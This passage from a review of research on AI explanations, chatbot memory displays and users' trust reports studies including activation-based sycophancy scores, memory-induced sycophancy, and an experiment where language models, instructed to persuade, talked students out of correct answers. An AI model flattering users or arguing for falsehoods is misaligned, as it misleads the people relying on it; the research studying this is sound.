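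Users may also need to know when evidence is missing. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed people pairs of chatbot responses, one clearly better supported or more complete than the other, and asked which they trusted more. They then showed them the same pair with explanations. Depending on the pair, the explanations listed or linked the supporting passages, or identified aspects of the topic that a response had left out. A response without sources was labelled as having "no traceable origin".

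People chose the better response in 84 of 300 comparisons without the explanations and 165 of 300 with them. The change is large, but the explanations came close to stating which response was worse, and people saw each pair twice in a row, so they could have guessed what the researchers expected. Only 21 people took part, and six of them completed every set of questions. Perhaps more surprisingly, people still didn't favour the better response in 135 of the comparisons with explanations. Their comments suggest this was because they often preferred clearer or more practical responses, and some thought sources were irrelevant to matters of opinion.

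Every notice in the experiment was true because the researchers had controlled how each response was produced. A working assistant would have to detect unsupported claims itself, and if it missed one, the absence of a notice might reassure the user.

### Which features inform, and which only persuade?

A feature of an explanation can help people judge an answer only if it appears more often with right answers than with wrong ones, or the reverse, and if people respond to it accordingly. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) measured both in *AI, Take the Wheel*. They ran trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players teamed up with AI agents. On the questions that players and agents worked on together, the players agreed on an answer, saw answers from two agents with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer.

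The researchers analysed 57 features of the explanations. Whether an explanation showed an understanding of the question, as rated by a language model, predicted with 76 per cent accuracy whether the agent was right. Coherent reasoning predicted this with 72 per cent accuracy. But neither was among the best predictors of which explanations the players chose. Those included quotations (70 per cent) and overlap in wording (63 per cent). Grounding in evidence was the only feature that ranked high as a predictor of both. When an explanation cited specific clues from the question, players made 12 per cent more of the switches they should have made from a wrong answer to a right one.

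Citing clues may not have caused the better decisions, because agents that cite clues may also be better at trivia or may have cited them on easier questions. From recordings of the games, the researchers judged that players who revised their answers relied on an explanation in only 4.4 per cent of cases, and on whether the AIs agreed in 54.8 per cent. When players relied on confidence scores, they got the right answer only 52.3 per cent of the time, because a score of 90 from one agent did not mean the same as a 90 from another.

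Longer and more fluent explanations persuade people but don't help them judge whether an answer is right, since a model can write just as much in support of a wrong one. The same is true of quotations and statistics unless the reader can see where they come from. A contradiction does help if the reader notices it. Stated confidence helps if it matches the model's chance of being right, which a developer can test, but otherwise it misleads.

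The best evidence is for sources that people can open. In a fairly large randomised experiment by Kim and colleagues, these sources made people less likely to accept wrong answers and more likely to accept right ones. How much they help depends on whether they are real and relevant. Arguments for and against an answer may have both effects too, and full reasoning traces may help people recognise right answers, but Palod and colleagues' study is too small to establish either.

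## Does it help to show users what a chatbot remembers and how it is disposed to behave?

A link beside an answer lets the user check it against a source. But the answer may also depend on what the chatbot has stored about the user and on the conversation so far. Some companies now show users part of what their chatbots have stored, and researchers have built displays of a model's internal state.

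### How a chatbot adapts without retraining

A chatbot with memory adapts through notes that a program adds to the model's input, while the model's weights stay the same. *PersistBench* (2026), a test of how language models use stored memories, reports that ChatGPT can write these notes after each message and Claude can write them at the end of a session.

Many systems then add every note to each new conversation, not just the relevant ones. Suppose the notes include "Prefers no meetings on Friday afternoons" and "Is training for a marathon". Both can help the model draft a weekly plan, but it might also mention the marathon in a job application. *PersistBench* calls this kind of error cross-domain leakage. It also tests for memory-induced sycophancy, in which stored information leads the model to tell users what they want to hear.

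A chatbot can also change its manner within a single conversation, since each reply depends on all the messages before it. A model that begins by giving frank criticism may drift into flattery after a series of emotional messages, even if it has no stored memories.

Users make few of the decisions about what a chatbot remembers. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, analysed 2,050 memories from the ChatGPT histories of 80 people. Only 4 per cent followed an explicit request, such as a message containing "remember". The true share may be higher, because the paper lists only English search terms and 60 per cent of the participants lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain. About half of the memories contained psychological information, such as a fear of failure. The researchers judged that 84 per cent of the memories came directly from what the user had said.

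### What users can see and edit

ChatGPT's memory has become harder to show in full as it has improved. According to OpenAI's June 2026 announcement, *Dreaming*, the memory began in April 2024 as a list of saved notes. A year later OpenAI added a background process that draws on many past conversations, and the 2026 version relies on this process much more. The new version can change "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore" after the trip, whereas a saved note would have gone out of date.

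OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the company's help page, describes what users can open, depending on their plan and region:

| View | What it shows | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Saved memories (the older system) | A list of individual notes | Information drawn from past chats |
| Memory summary | An overview of what ChatGPT may use | Less relevant details, and some information from other sources |
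| Sources, below a reply | Chats, notes, files or emails that contributed | Other factors that shaped the reply |

Users can correct the summary, but some controls do less than their names suggest. "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT mention a topic less often but does not delete the information, and deleting a chat may not delete a note that ChatGPT made from it.

Anthropic gave users of its chatbot Claude a memory summary they could read and edit, and incognito chats that neither use memory nor add to it. It has since moved users to a newer system that also lets them review and edit what Claude has saved. According to Engadget's *How to edit Claude's memory*, the company has been adding controls for editing specific topics.

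*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a survey of the technology, notes that users and developers lack tools to trace which memories a system retrieved and how these influenced its output. OpenAI's Sources view partly solves the first problem. To measure a note's influence, a developer could generate the reply several times with the note and several times without it, then compare the results. This would be like deleting "deadline" from Bob's message to see whether the message changes folders, but it would require extra computing for every note.

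### What users think a chatbot stores

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 Chinese chatbot users, mostly students, about ChatGPT's memory. ("RAG" stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program finds relevant text and adds it to the model's input.) The researchers found four views of how memory works:

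- Some people thought that it lasted only until the end of a conversation.
- Some thought that the company trained the model on their chats, so that private information might reach other users.
- Some thought that the model picked out or summarised important points and stored them, which is roughly correct.
- Many said they didn't know, including an AI researcher who had never used the feature.

These beliefs can affect what people disclose. Someone who thinks that closing the window erases everything may confide more. Training is not how a chatbot remembers a user, but it is reasonable to worry about chats being used for training, since OpenAI states that it may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models unless the user turns this off.

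Participants wanted to see how memories shaped answers, much as CALO's users had wanted to know its sources. One complained that ChatGPT showed when it had updated a memory but not which memory it was using. Others wanted to know why it had used a memory, which old memory a new one had replaced, and what it had inferred about them. One participant had asked about combustion, and the subject later came up in answers about unrelated coursework. If ChatGPT had shown which memory it was using, that user could have found the cause.

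Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, watched 20 students use Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's Edge browser, to research a cooking ingredient and plan a day out. Most students thought of Copilot as a search engine that summarised its results, which was close to the truth. But many also believed that the same question would get the same answer later if the sources had not changed. This assumption is risky with any language model, because its output can vary by chance, and especially with one that adds new notes to its input.

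The students took Copilot's citations as a sign of accuracy, usually without opening them. One student opened a link while reading about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme and found a website about talking to people in distress. No student asked Copilot how it produced its answers or what would happen to their data. People who tell interviewers they want explanations may therefore never ask for one, which is a reason to show the relevant memory beside the reply.

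When people review a chatbot's stored memories, they can find faults in them. In *Biased or Personalized?* (2026), the 14 of 20 participants who had saved ChatGPT memories to review generally found them accurate, but several noticed notes that were out of date or came from a one-off conversation. Seeing memories might also make people share more. In *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), an interview study about disclosing a disability to chatbots, one participant said they might use the assistant more if they could see what it would save.

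### Showing users the model's picture of them

A list of notes can't show everything a model infers, because some of its guesses exist only in its activations. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe TalkTuner, which they built to display four of these guesses: the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They trained probes on conversations that language models had written while playing different kinds of user. A panel beside the chat shows each guess and the system's confidence in it. If the user changes a guess, the program shifts the model's activations to match and generates a new answer.

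These shifts in the model's internal representation of the user changed its answers. When asked how to get to Hawaii, LLaMa2Chat-13B first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's status to low, it said there were no direct flights. This shows that the representation can affect an answer. But the shift may be stronger than the model's ordinary guess about the user, so the example doesn't prove that the guess had the same effect in an unaltered conversation.

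Nineteen people, nearly all of them students or researchers, used TalkTuner to get advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, the chatbot's guesses about their age, gender and education were right 78 per cent of the time on average. Ten participants linked their trust to the accuracy of these guesses, and some trusted the chatbot more when the guesses were right. Trust often fell when people discovered stereotyped answers. Three participants received more detailed advice after setting their gender to male.

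The extra trust may have been misplaced, because a correct guess about someone's age doesn't make a travel plan correct. A wrong guess about the user can still accurately explain the model's behaviour. When the chatbot recommended dresses to one man, the panel showed that the model had classed him as female, which explained the unsuitable advice.

### How to compute a behaviour display

TalkTuner describes the user, but similar methods can describe the chatbot. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab built displays of traits such as empathy, toxicity and sycophancy. For sycophancy, the calculation works like this:

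1. The researchers write pairs of instructions, one telling the model to be sycophantic and the other telling it to be honest. The model answers the same questions under both.
2. Another language model checks the answers, and the researchers discard any that don't show the intended behaviour.
3. They average the model's activations over each set of answers and subtract one average from the other. The result, v, is the direction for sycophancy.
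4. During a chat, they take the activation a at the last token before the model starts its reply and project it onto v.

v = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

score = (a · v) ÷ ‖v‖²

The program computes a · v by multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results. ‖v‖ is the length of v. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the average activation is (4, 5) for sycophantic answers and (1, 1) for honest ones. Then v, the difference between them, is (3, 4), and ‖v‖² is 3² + 4² = 25. If the current activation is (2, 1), the score is (2 × 3 + 1 × 4) ÷ 25 = 0.4. If flattering messages from the user move the activation to (3, 3), the score rises to 21 ÷ 25 = 0.84.

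The researchers then divide the scores by the most extreme ones they could produce, so the display runs from 0 to 100 per cent for each trait and its opposite. It labels positive scores "sycophantic" and negative ones "honest".

The zero point is a weakness, because in the example the average honest answer scores (3 + 4) ÷ 25 = 0.28, so the display would label it mildly sycophantic. Neither the formula nor the rescaling corrects this. To check the scores, the researchers had a language model write instructions for different levels of each trait and tested whether the scores rose with the levels. In their later study the scores did, with R² (the share of variation that a straight line accounts for) at 0.90 or more for all six traits. But R² would be just as high if every score were 0.3 too large. So the check is good evidence that a higher score means more of the trait, but it doesn't show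 that a score just above zero means the trait is present.

### Trust and design choices

In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked 80 people to write instructions for an emotional support chatbot, then chat with it for ten minutes. The chatbot ran on Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model. Forty-two people saw a circular chart of the traits their instructions were likely to produce, and could revise the instructions. The other 38 saw only definitions of the traits.

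| | No display | Display |
|---|---|---|
| Trust after the chat (1 to 7) | 5.13 | 5.60 |
| Versions of the instructions | 1.58 | 1.64 |
| Messages sent | 9.13 | 8.19 |
| Achieved the desired character (1 to 7) | 5.97 | 6.21 |

Only the difference in trust was statistically significant (d = 0.46, p = 0.042, where d is the difference measured in standard deviations). The display did not significantly change how often people revised their instructions, what traits their final chatbots had or how confident people felt about predicting unwanted behaviour.

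It is doubtful that the display increased trust. The group shown the display already reported more trust before seeing it, by about 0.3 standard deviations. That difference could easily be due to chance, but it may explain much of the later difference in trust, since the change in trust did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.44). If the display did increase trust, the increase had no obvious justification, because people who saw the display did not design a measurably different chatbot.

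One participant had asked for honesty, saw on the chart that the chatbot did not prioritise it, and then received false information. The chart was useful in this case, but its readings for such traits were not very reliable. R² was below 0.6 for sycophancy and 0.34 for hallucination, compared with up to 0.90 for other traits.

### Predicting and judging behaviour

*Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) tested people's judgement more directly. Its 246 participants read a chatbot's instructions, predicted how strongly it would show six traits, chatted with it for ten minutes and then rated the traits again. They did this in two sessions, each with a different chatbot. In the first session, nobody saw a chart of the traits. In the second, one group again saw no chart, another saw a fixed chart computed from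 the instructions, and a third saw a chart that updated after every message, with a graph of how each trait had changed.

The researchers compared people's ratings with the scores from the model's activations. For the ratings after the chat, they used the average score over the conversation.

| Comparison | Reduction in error (d) | p |
|---|---|---|
| Either display v. none, predicting before the chat | 0.49 | < 0.001 |
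| Either display v. none, judging after the chat | 0.36 | 0.008 |
| Updating v. fixed display, judging after the chat | 0.32 | 0.037 |

An effect of 0.36 means that a randomly chosen person with a display would be more accurate than one without about 60 per cent of the time. The benefit came mostly in conversations with a chatbot instructed to role-play, whose behaviour varied more than an ordinary assistant's.

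People without a display also became more confident. They rated their ability to predict the chatbot 0.41 points higher out of 7, and their trust in it 0.27 points higher, although they had become no better at judging it. Neither rating rose among people with a display. This suggests that the displays limited overconfidence, but directly comparing the changes between groups would give stronger evidence than finding a significant rise in one group and none in the others. The results also don't support the idea that such displays raise trust.

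The gains in accuracy are harder to interpret, because the researchers measured accuracy against the display's own scores. Karny and colleagues acknowledge that the prediction task mainly tested whether people could read the chart, which was visible next to the rating form. They argue that the later ratings required more than reading, since people had to judge the whole conversation. But people with the updating display had seen the score after every message and could roughly average the scores they remembered.

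People may also have learned how the display uses its scale. If a chatbot's empathy score is +0.4 on a scale from −1 to +1, ratings of +1 and −0.2 are both off by 0.6, though only the first correctly identifies the chatbot as empathetic. A chart full of moderate scores could therefore reduce error just by teaching people to avoid extreme ratings.

One participant ignored the display because they could "read how the AI responded". They had asked for advice on making friends, found the chatbot "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the highest empathy rating. The chatbot's empathy score averaged −0.38, so the researchers counted the rating as a large error. But they did not have independent readers rate the replies, and the participant may have been right. In another conversation, the participant's impression matched the score. This participant saw a fixed chart showing slight empathy but found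 the chatbot "robotic and uncaring", and its empathy score had dropped sharply when the subject changed to personal finance.

The sycophancy score may be the least useful in practice. In simulated conversations with the ordinary assistant, messages designed to provoke sycophancy raised the sycophancy score by only 0.06, while messages designed to provoke empathy raised the empathy score by 0.66.

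The model, Llama-3.1-8B, was again small, and nobody knows whether the results hold for the far larger models behind today's chatbots. Karny and colleagues could compute the scores because anyone can download the model and inspect its activations. Users of a closed chatbot would depend on its developer for the display, and the researchers warn that a company could make its product look less sycophantic than it is.

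### Wanting a display and judging better with it

Studies fairly consistently find that people want these displays. TalkTuner's participants rated their desire to see what the model had inferred about them at an average of 6.11 out of 7. In *Neural Transparency*, people rated the chart 5.98 out of 7 for helpfulness and 6.05 for wanting to see it again, though it had not changed what they designed. Participants gave these ratings at the end of short sessions with a tool that was new to them. In the disability study, the interviewer proposed several of the memory controls, which may have made it easier for participants to say they wanted them.

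The evidence that people judge better with a display comes mainly from the 2026 experiment and concerns the chatbot's manner. Neither that experiment nor the two earlier display studies measured whether people accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones. *Tailored to you* (2026) comes closer, as it tested whether personalisation made people accept incorrect information. It randomly assigned them a chatbot that kept nothing between sessions, one that remembered earlier sessions or one that already had their answers to a background survey. This tests the effect of memory, not of showing it to users. A test of disclosure would give every participant a chatbot with memory and show only half of them which notes it had used.

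Memory notes are promising to test because users can easily check them. Users know whether they still avoid meetings on Friday afternoons, but they have no comparable way to check a sycophancy score of 0.4. However, a correct note rules out only one kind of error. If the assistant proposes a Thursday meeting and shows that it took the Friday preference into account, the user still has to find out whether the other person is free.

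## How does trust change as an assistant learns, errs and recovers?

A memory note that is correct today may be out of date next month, and a chatbot's manner can drift within a single conversation. Users have to adjust their trust in an adaptive assistant as these changes happen. Researchers often measure trust only once, at the end of a session, so they can miss most of the changes in trust along the way.

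Suppose an email assistant files 60, 80, 90 and then 60 per cent of messages correctly over four periods, and two people rate their trust in it after each period on a scale from 1 to 7. One gives ratings of 3, 5, 6 and 3, and the other gives 3 every time. Both give the same final rating, even though the first person's trust followed the assistant's performance closely and the second person's did not.

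Holliday and colleagues looked for such patterns with AutoCoder, which helps researchers label passages of interview transcripts by topic. Fifteen students and university staff labelled three passages by hand, and AutoCoder labelled the rest and learned from their corrections. One group could see which words and punctuation had led to each label, and the other saw only the labels.

The published trust curves come from four participants, two who saw explanations and two who did not. With explanations, trust rose until about the middle of the task and then fell back to its starting level. Without explanations, it was highest at the first rating, before AutoCoder had labelled anything, and then declined. The researchers considered these four representative of their groups but chose them because their spoken comments were the most revealing. Across all 15 participants, explanations made no significant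 difference to overall trust, so the curves are only examples of how trust can change.

The comments suggest that the two groups judged AutoCoder on different grounds. The people with explanations talked mainly about how well it was doing, while those without talked mainly about not knowing how it worked. When its labels seemed to get worse, one person in the first group said, "I think I got a bit optimistic for the AutoCoder". If AutoCoder really was getting worse, that group's loss of trust was a success for the explanations. Holliday and colleagues did not report its accuracy at each rating, so we can't tell from the curves whether trust was well placed.

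### A fault and the days after it

*Trust Development and Explainability* (Zafari, de Pagter and colleagues, 2024) followed 171 people for seven days, which gives an assistant more time to fail and recover than a one-hour study does. Each day, participants studied a text about technology and then took a short quiz. An assistant called PLANT helped them study by picking out the most relevant parts of the text. PLANT appeared to personalise its help, for instance by offering highlights, bullet points or an audio summary, but the researchers had prepared everything by hand, so it did not learn from anyone.

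On the fourth day, PLANT directed 82 participants to the wrong parts of the text. About half of all participants could read a general description of how PLANT worked. Those in this group who received the faulty recommendation also got a notice that one of PLANT's language models had malfunctioned and that the problem was now solved. They could click to see which passages PLANT should have recommended.

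| Groups compared | Average trust (0 to 100) | p |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1: with v. without explanations | 86.2 v. 85.0 | 0.56 |
| Day 4: faulty v. correct recommendation | 74.4 v. 86.7 | < 0.01 |
| Day 5, after the fault: with v. without explanations | 84.8 v. 79.7 | 0.19 |

In a study by Zafari and colleagues, a fault in the recommendations clearly lowered trust. Trust then seemed to recover faster with explanations, but the researchers treat this as a trend because the groups did not differ significantly on day 5. Among people who received only correct recommendations, explanations made no significant difference to trust over the week.

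One of their tests is more favourable to explanations. Trust rose significantly more from day 4 to day 5 among people who had them (p < 0.05), but the two groups' averages over those two days hardly differed. If people with explanations were about five points higher on day 5, they must have been lower on day 4, so they had more trust to regain. The notice may have drawn their attention to the fault, if they read it before giving their day 4 rating, or the groups may have differed by chance.

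The notice also combined an explanation with a promise that the problem was solved, so their effects can't be separated in this study. The promise was true, because PLANT's last three recommendations were correct. If the fault had returned, people who had regained their trust quickly would have been worse off. A notice that names the faulty part could still prevent misplaced blame like that among CALO's users, if the system can identify that part correctly.

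Studies this long are hard to run. Zafari and colleagues first tried a seven-week version with 75 people, and only 13 finished it.

### Does the order of good and bad experiences matter?

Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues (2021), in *Second Chance for a First Impression?*, varied when the errors occurred. In three sessions over a week, 201 people searched for housing on behalf of imaginary tenants. Each search offered 12 homes, only one of which met all the tenant's requirements. Participants could ask an intelligent system for a suggestion, which came without an explanation. Within a session, its suggestions were either all correct or all incorrect. The researchers divided participants among all eight possible sequences of correct and incorrect sessions.

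Trust generally followed performance. It fell when a bad session followed a good one. When two good sessions followed a bad first one, trust rose after each good session. Among people whose system was always wrong, the share who asked it for help fell from 54 per cent in the first search to 29 per cent in the last.

People were also good at rejecting bad suggestions. Of those who looked at a suggestion, about 62 per cent submitted it when it was right and 15 per cent when it was wrong. This gap of 47 percentage points is wider than in most experiments with explanations. Participants could open a home's details and compare them with the list of requirements, the kind of check Fok and Weld consider essential.

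Tolmeijer and colleagues also conclude that first impressions matter. Averaged over all three sessions, people whose only good session came first reported more trust than people whose only good session came last (p = 0.013). But if trust carries over from one session to the next, a good first session can raise all three ratings, while a good last session can raise only one, so the same difference would appear even if first impressions had no special weight. A fairer test would give both groups several more identical sessions and then compare their trust.

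Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024) tested explanations over repeated use in *Understanding Trust and Reliance Development in AI Advice*. Participants estimated the prison sentences in 20 criminal cases, first alone and then with a simulated AI's advice. The advice was either highly accurate or much less accurate, and it came with either a human-like or an abstract explanation. People trusted the accurate AI more and relied on it more, and their trust in it grew over the 20 cases. Human-like explanations increased reliance only when the AI was accurate. Every participant saw explanations, so the experiment can't show what would have happened without them.

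People's trust and reliance in earlier cases also predicted their trust and reliance in later ones. Kahr's 2025 doctoral thesis, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, adds a study of delivery planning over four sessions and interviews with logistics staff who had used an AI planning tool for several years. Kahr concludes that early experiences can anchor people's behaviour and lead to temporary over-reliance or under-reliance, and that people tolerate errors better as they become familiar with a system. Such tolerance is reasonable if the errors stay rare and occur where the user expects them.

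### When a more accurate version causes more mistakes

As an assistant learns, it can start making errors in cases the user has stopped checking. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, imagine a doctor whose AI predicts with 95 per cent accuracy whether patients will have to return to hospital. After a year, the doctor has learned that its advice on elderly patients is reliable. The developer then installs a version that is 98 per cent accurate but makes mistakes about elderly patients. The doctor may make wrong decisions about these patients by continuing to trust the AI's advice.

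To measure this problem, Bansal and colleagues define a compatibility score:

compatibility score = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version got right

A score of 1 means the new version makes no new errors. Suppose an email assistant files 80 of 100 messages correctly. Its user has learned which kinds of message it gets wrong and always checks those. The assistant then learns from more data, and its accuracy rises to 90 per cent. The table shows two ways this could happen.

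| | Old version | Compatible update | Incompatible update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages filed correctly | 80 | 90 | 90 |
| Still correct, of the 80 the old version got right | | 80 | 72 |
| Compatibility score | | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Errors among the 20 messages the user checks | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| Errors the user misses | 0 | 0 | 8 |

Both updates halve the number of errors. The user still catches every error after the compatible update, but misses eight after the incompatible one, having missed none before. A score of 0.9 is close to the worst possible here, because even if all ten of the new version's errors fell on messages that the old one got right, the score would be 70 ÷ 80, or 0.875. A developer therefore has to consider both versions' accuracy when interpreting the score.

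Bansal and colleagues tested the effect with a game in which people and an AI called Marvin judged whether objects were defective. Players earned 4 cents for accepting a right answer and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could instead have the correct answer computed for them, which earned nothing. Marvin was right 80 per cent of the time, and its errors followed a pattern. For example, it might get all blue squares wrong. Always accepting its answers would have earned nothing on average, so players had to learn the pattern to make money.

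Halfway through the 150 rounds, some players received an update that raised Marvin's accuracy to 85 per cent. If the remaining errors were a subset of the old ones, for example only small blue squares, these players did better than before. If the update introduced errors on other objects, they did worse than players who had kept the less accurate version, because they had to learn a new pattern of errors.

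Ordinary retraining often produces a new version that is incompatible with the old one. In one study, classifiers trained on 5,000 examples to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans performed better overall than earlier ones trained on 200, but their compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. At the lowest score, the new version got wrong 60 per cent of the cases that the old version had got right.

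Developers can reduce the problem by adding a penalty during training:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases the old version got right

"Loss" measures how wrong the predictions are, and training minimises it. A larger λ penalises new errors more heavily, so the new version stays correct on more of the cases the old one got right. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) notes that this will probably lower accuracy, because it forces the new version to predict much as the old one did. In the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, the first gains in compatibility reduced accuracy only a little, and later gains reduced it more.

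The score gives all new errors equal weight, but an error does little harm if the user would have checked the output anyway. Bansal and colleagues therefore also define compatibility with a particular user's mental model, which requires the new version to be right only in cases where the old version was right and the user trusted it. This suits an assistant that learns from one person, though the developer would need a way to find out which outputs that person trusts.

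Bansal and colleagues suggest that developers might release a less compatible version if they could explain to users how the model had changed. If the email assistant notified users that airline messages may now go to the bin, for example, they would know what to start checking. The researchers did not test this idea. Testing it would be more relevant to adaptive assistants than another comparison of explanations for single answers.

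### What happens without feedback?

Marvin's players immediately learned the result of each decision, but a user of a real assistant may never find out that an answer was wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how much this matters. The third, with 420 students, is the most informative because the researchers chose at random who received feedback.

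The students first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability, logic and facts. They then reconsidered five of them with help from an assistant. Some discussed each question with GPT-4.5, a language model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. Others saw only one line giving the assistant's answer. For the first four questions, the assistant was either always right or always wrong. The fifth was the question that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the assistant always supported the wrong answer. The table shows how many students switched to that wrong answer.

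| | After four right answers | After four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line answer, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line answer, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

When students learned the correct answer after each question, they followed an assistant with a good record much more often than one with a bad record. Without feedback, the assistant's record made no significant difference. An assistant that had been wrong four times in a row still talked nearly half of the students out of an answer they had been sure of.

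Feedback helped students set their overall level of trust, but it did not protect them from an unexpected error. In conversations, students who had seen the assistant proved right four times were the most likely to accept its final wrong answer, even though their trust matched its record.

The arguments also increased over-reliance. Across all conditions, 42 per cent of students accepted the wrong answer after a conversation, compared with 17 per cent after a one-line answer. A conversation differs from an explanation in several ways, but this result fits the evidence that fluent reasons can make people accept wrong answers.

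Trust seemed to start high and fall when feedback revealed errors, although Jones and colleagues had expected it to build up gradually. In the fourth experiment, with adults recruited online, GPT-5 persuaded 83 per cent of the people who disagreed with it on the first question. After four right answers, it persuaded 90 per cent, which was not a significant increase. When it had been right only half of the time, the figure was 55 per cent.

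People's ratings of an assistant did not always match how they used it. In the first experiment, people who had received feedback rated the always-wrong assistant's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61 per cent adopted its answer to a final question they were unsure about. In the second, people received no feedback but still sensed that the always-wrong assistant made more errors than the always-right one. Even so, they adopted the two assistants' final answers about equally often (89 and 90 per cent). A trust questionnaire alone would have overstated how well people protected themselves against wrong answers.

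People could sometimes resist false claims without feedback, but mainly when they already knew the answer. Pooling the four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated that when people were 90 per cent confident in their own answer, the language models were about 17 percentage points more persuasive arguing for the truth than for a falsehood. At 50 per cent confidence, the difference was about one point. This is discouraging because people often consult an assistant about things they are unsure of.

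The experiments probably exaggerate the danger in everyday use. The researchers told the models to be as persuasive as possible, allowed them to state falsehoods, and didn't pay participants for correct answers. Each participant also had only five short conversations, all in one session. But the need for feedback is likely to apply more widely, for instance to an email assistant whose user never opens the bin.

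### Matching the explanation to the user's trust

If too much trust and too little trust lead to different mistakes, the same explanation may not suit both. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) had people answer 30 questions in a row with advice from a simulated AI. After each question, participants learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Some were members of the public answering school science questions, and others were doctors diagnosing patients from written symptoms.

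Doctors' trust in the AI after one question predicted how much they relied on it for the next. When their first diagnosis differed from the AI's, doctors accepted 26 per cent of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high, compared with 8 per cent if it was lower. They rejected 68 per cent of its correct diagnoses if their trust was low, compared with 40 per cent otherwise.

The researchers then chose explanations according to the latest trust rating. When trust was below 5, people saw a few sentences supporting the AI's answer, and this reduced under-reliance. When trust was above 8, they saw a counter-explanation, which gave reasons why the answer might be wrong, and this reduced over-reliance. Showing either kind all the time worked less well. Doctors who always saw supporting explanations made less accurate final decisions than doctors who saw none.

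A further experiment involved 60 people and a real language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B. For each question, the model generated ten pieces of reasoning, each ending in an answer, and the program adopted the most common answer. When the user's trust was low, the program showed reasoning that supported this answer. When trust was high, it showed reasoning for the other answer, if the model had generated any.

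| | No explanations | Explanations chosen by trust |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice rejected, trust below 5 | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted, trust above 8 | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Correct decisions, trust below 5 or above 8 | 58.4% | 67.8% |

These large improvements may help explain why experiments that show everyone the same explanation find such small effects. But the groups are hard to compare because explanations can change trust, so the moments of low or high trust in one group may involve different people and questions from those in the other. People who saw supporting explanations also had to wait 15 seconds before deciding. In a separate test, a 10-second pause without any explanation reduced over-reliance when trust was high, so the extra time may account for part of the effect. A message that the AI was "thinking" did not help people whose trust was low.

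A working assistant would also need to estimate how much its user trusts it, since asking after every answer would be tiresome. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to do this using the record of right and wrong answers. Their best estimates had a correlation of only 0.51 with people's ratings and were poor at detecting moments of very high or low trust. Srinivasan and Thomason recommend telling users that the assistant is estimating their trust, since a company could use the estimates to manipulate them.

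A perfect estimate of a user's trust would still not show whether that trust was justified. In the main experiments, the AI was right at most 71 per cent of the time, so a trust rating above 8 was often too high. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that high trust may be appropriate when an AI is much more accurate than its user. If an assistant learned enough to be right 95 per cent of the time, questioning its answers whenever trust rose above 8 would mostly cast doubt on correct ones.

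## Does it matter whether users can correct what is explained?

A user who disagrees with the notice "Moved to the bin because you binned four messages from this sender" can usually only move the message back. The assistant then has to infer which part of its reasoning was wrong. In explanatory debugging, the user edits that reasoning directly, for example by telling the assistant not to consider the sender when deciding what to bin. Being able to make such corrections might make people more tolerant of faults and lead them to read explanations more closely.

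### How EluciDebug turns reasons into controls

Kulesza and colleagues built their email prototype, EluciDebug, around this idea. It sorts messages into two folders with a naive Bayes classifier, which multiplies probabilities together as if each word occurred independently of the others:

score for a folder = share of training messages in the folder × probability of each known word in the message

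probability of a word in a folder = (p + F) ÷ (sum of p for all known words + sum of F for all known words)

F is the number of times the word occurs in the folder's training messages. The smoothing term p, normally 1, stops a word that has never occurred in a folder from reducing the whole score to zero.

Suppose the Hockey and Baseball folders hold five messages each. The classifier's vocabulary has ten words, which occur a total of 40 times in each folder, so the denominator is 10 + 40 = 50. A message about a hockey team called the Tigers contains two of these words, "tiger" and "goal".

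| | Hockey | Baseball |
|---|---|---|
| "tiger" | (1 + 1) ÷ 50 = 0.04 | (1 + 5) ÷ 50 = 0.12 |
| "goal" | (1 + 3) ÷ 50 = 0.08 | (1 + 1) ÷ 50 = 0.04 |
| Share of training messages | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Score | 0.0016 | 0.0024 |

The classifier wrongly chooses Baseball, with a confidence of 0.0024 ÷ (0.0016 + 0.0024) = 60 per cent.

EluciDebug bases its explanation on these numbers. It prints each word in the colour of the folder where the word is more probable, at a size that depends on the ratio of the two probabilities. "Tiger" is three times as probable in Baseball as in Hockey, and "goal" is twice as probable in Hockey as in Baseball, so "tiger" is larger. Below the words, two bars show how many messages each folder holds, and a last line gives the confidence. A separate panel lists every word the classifier uses, with a bar for each folder. Users can add words, remove them or drag the bars.

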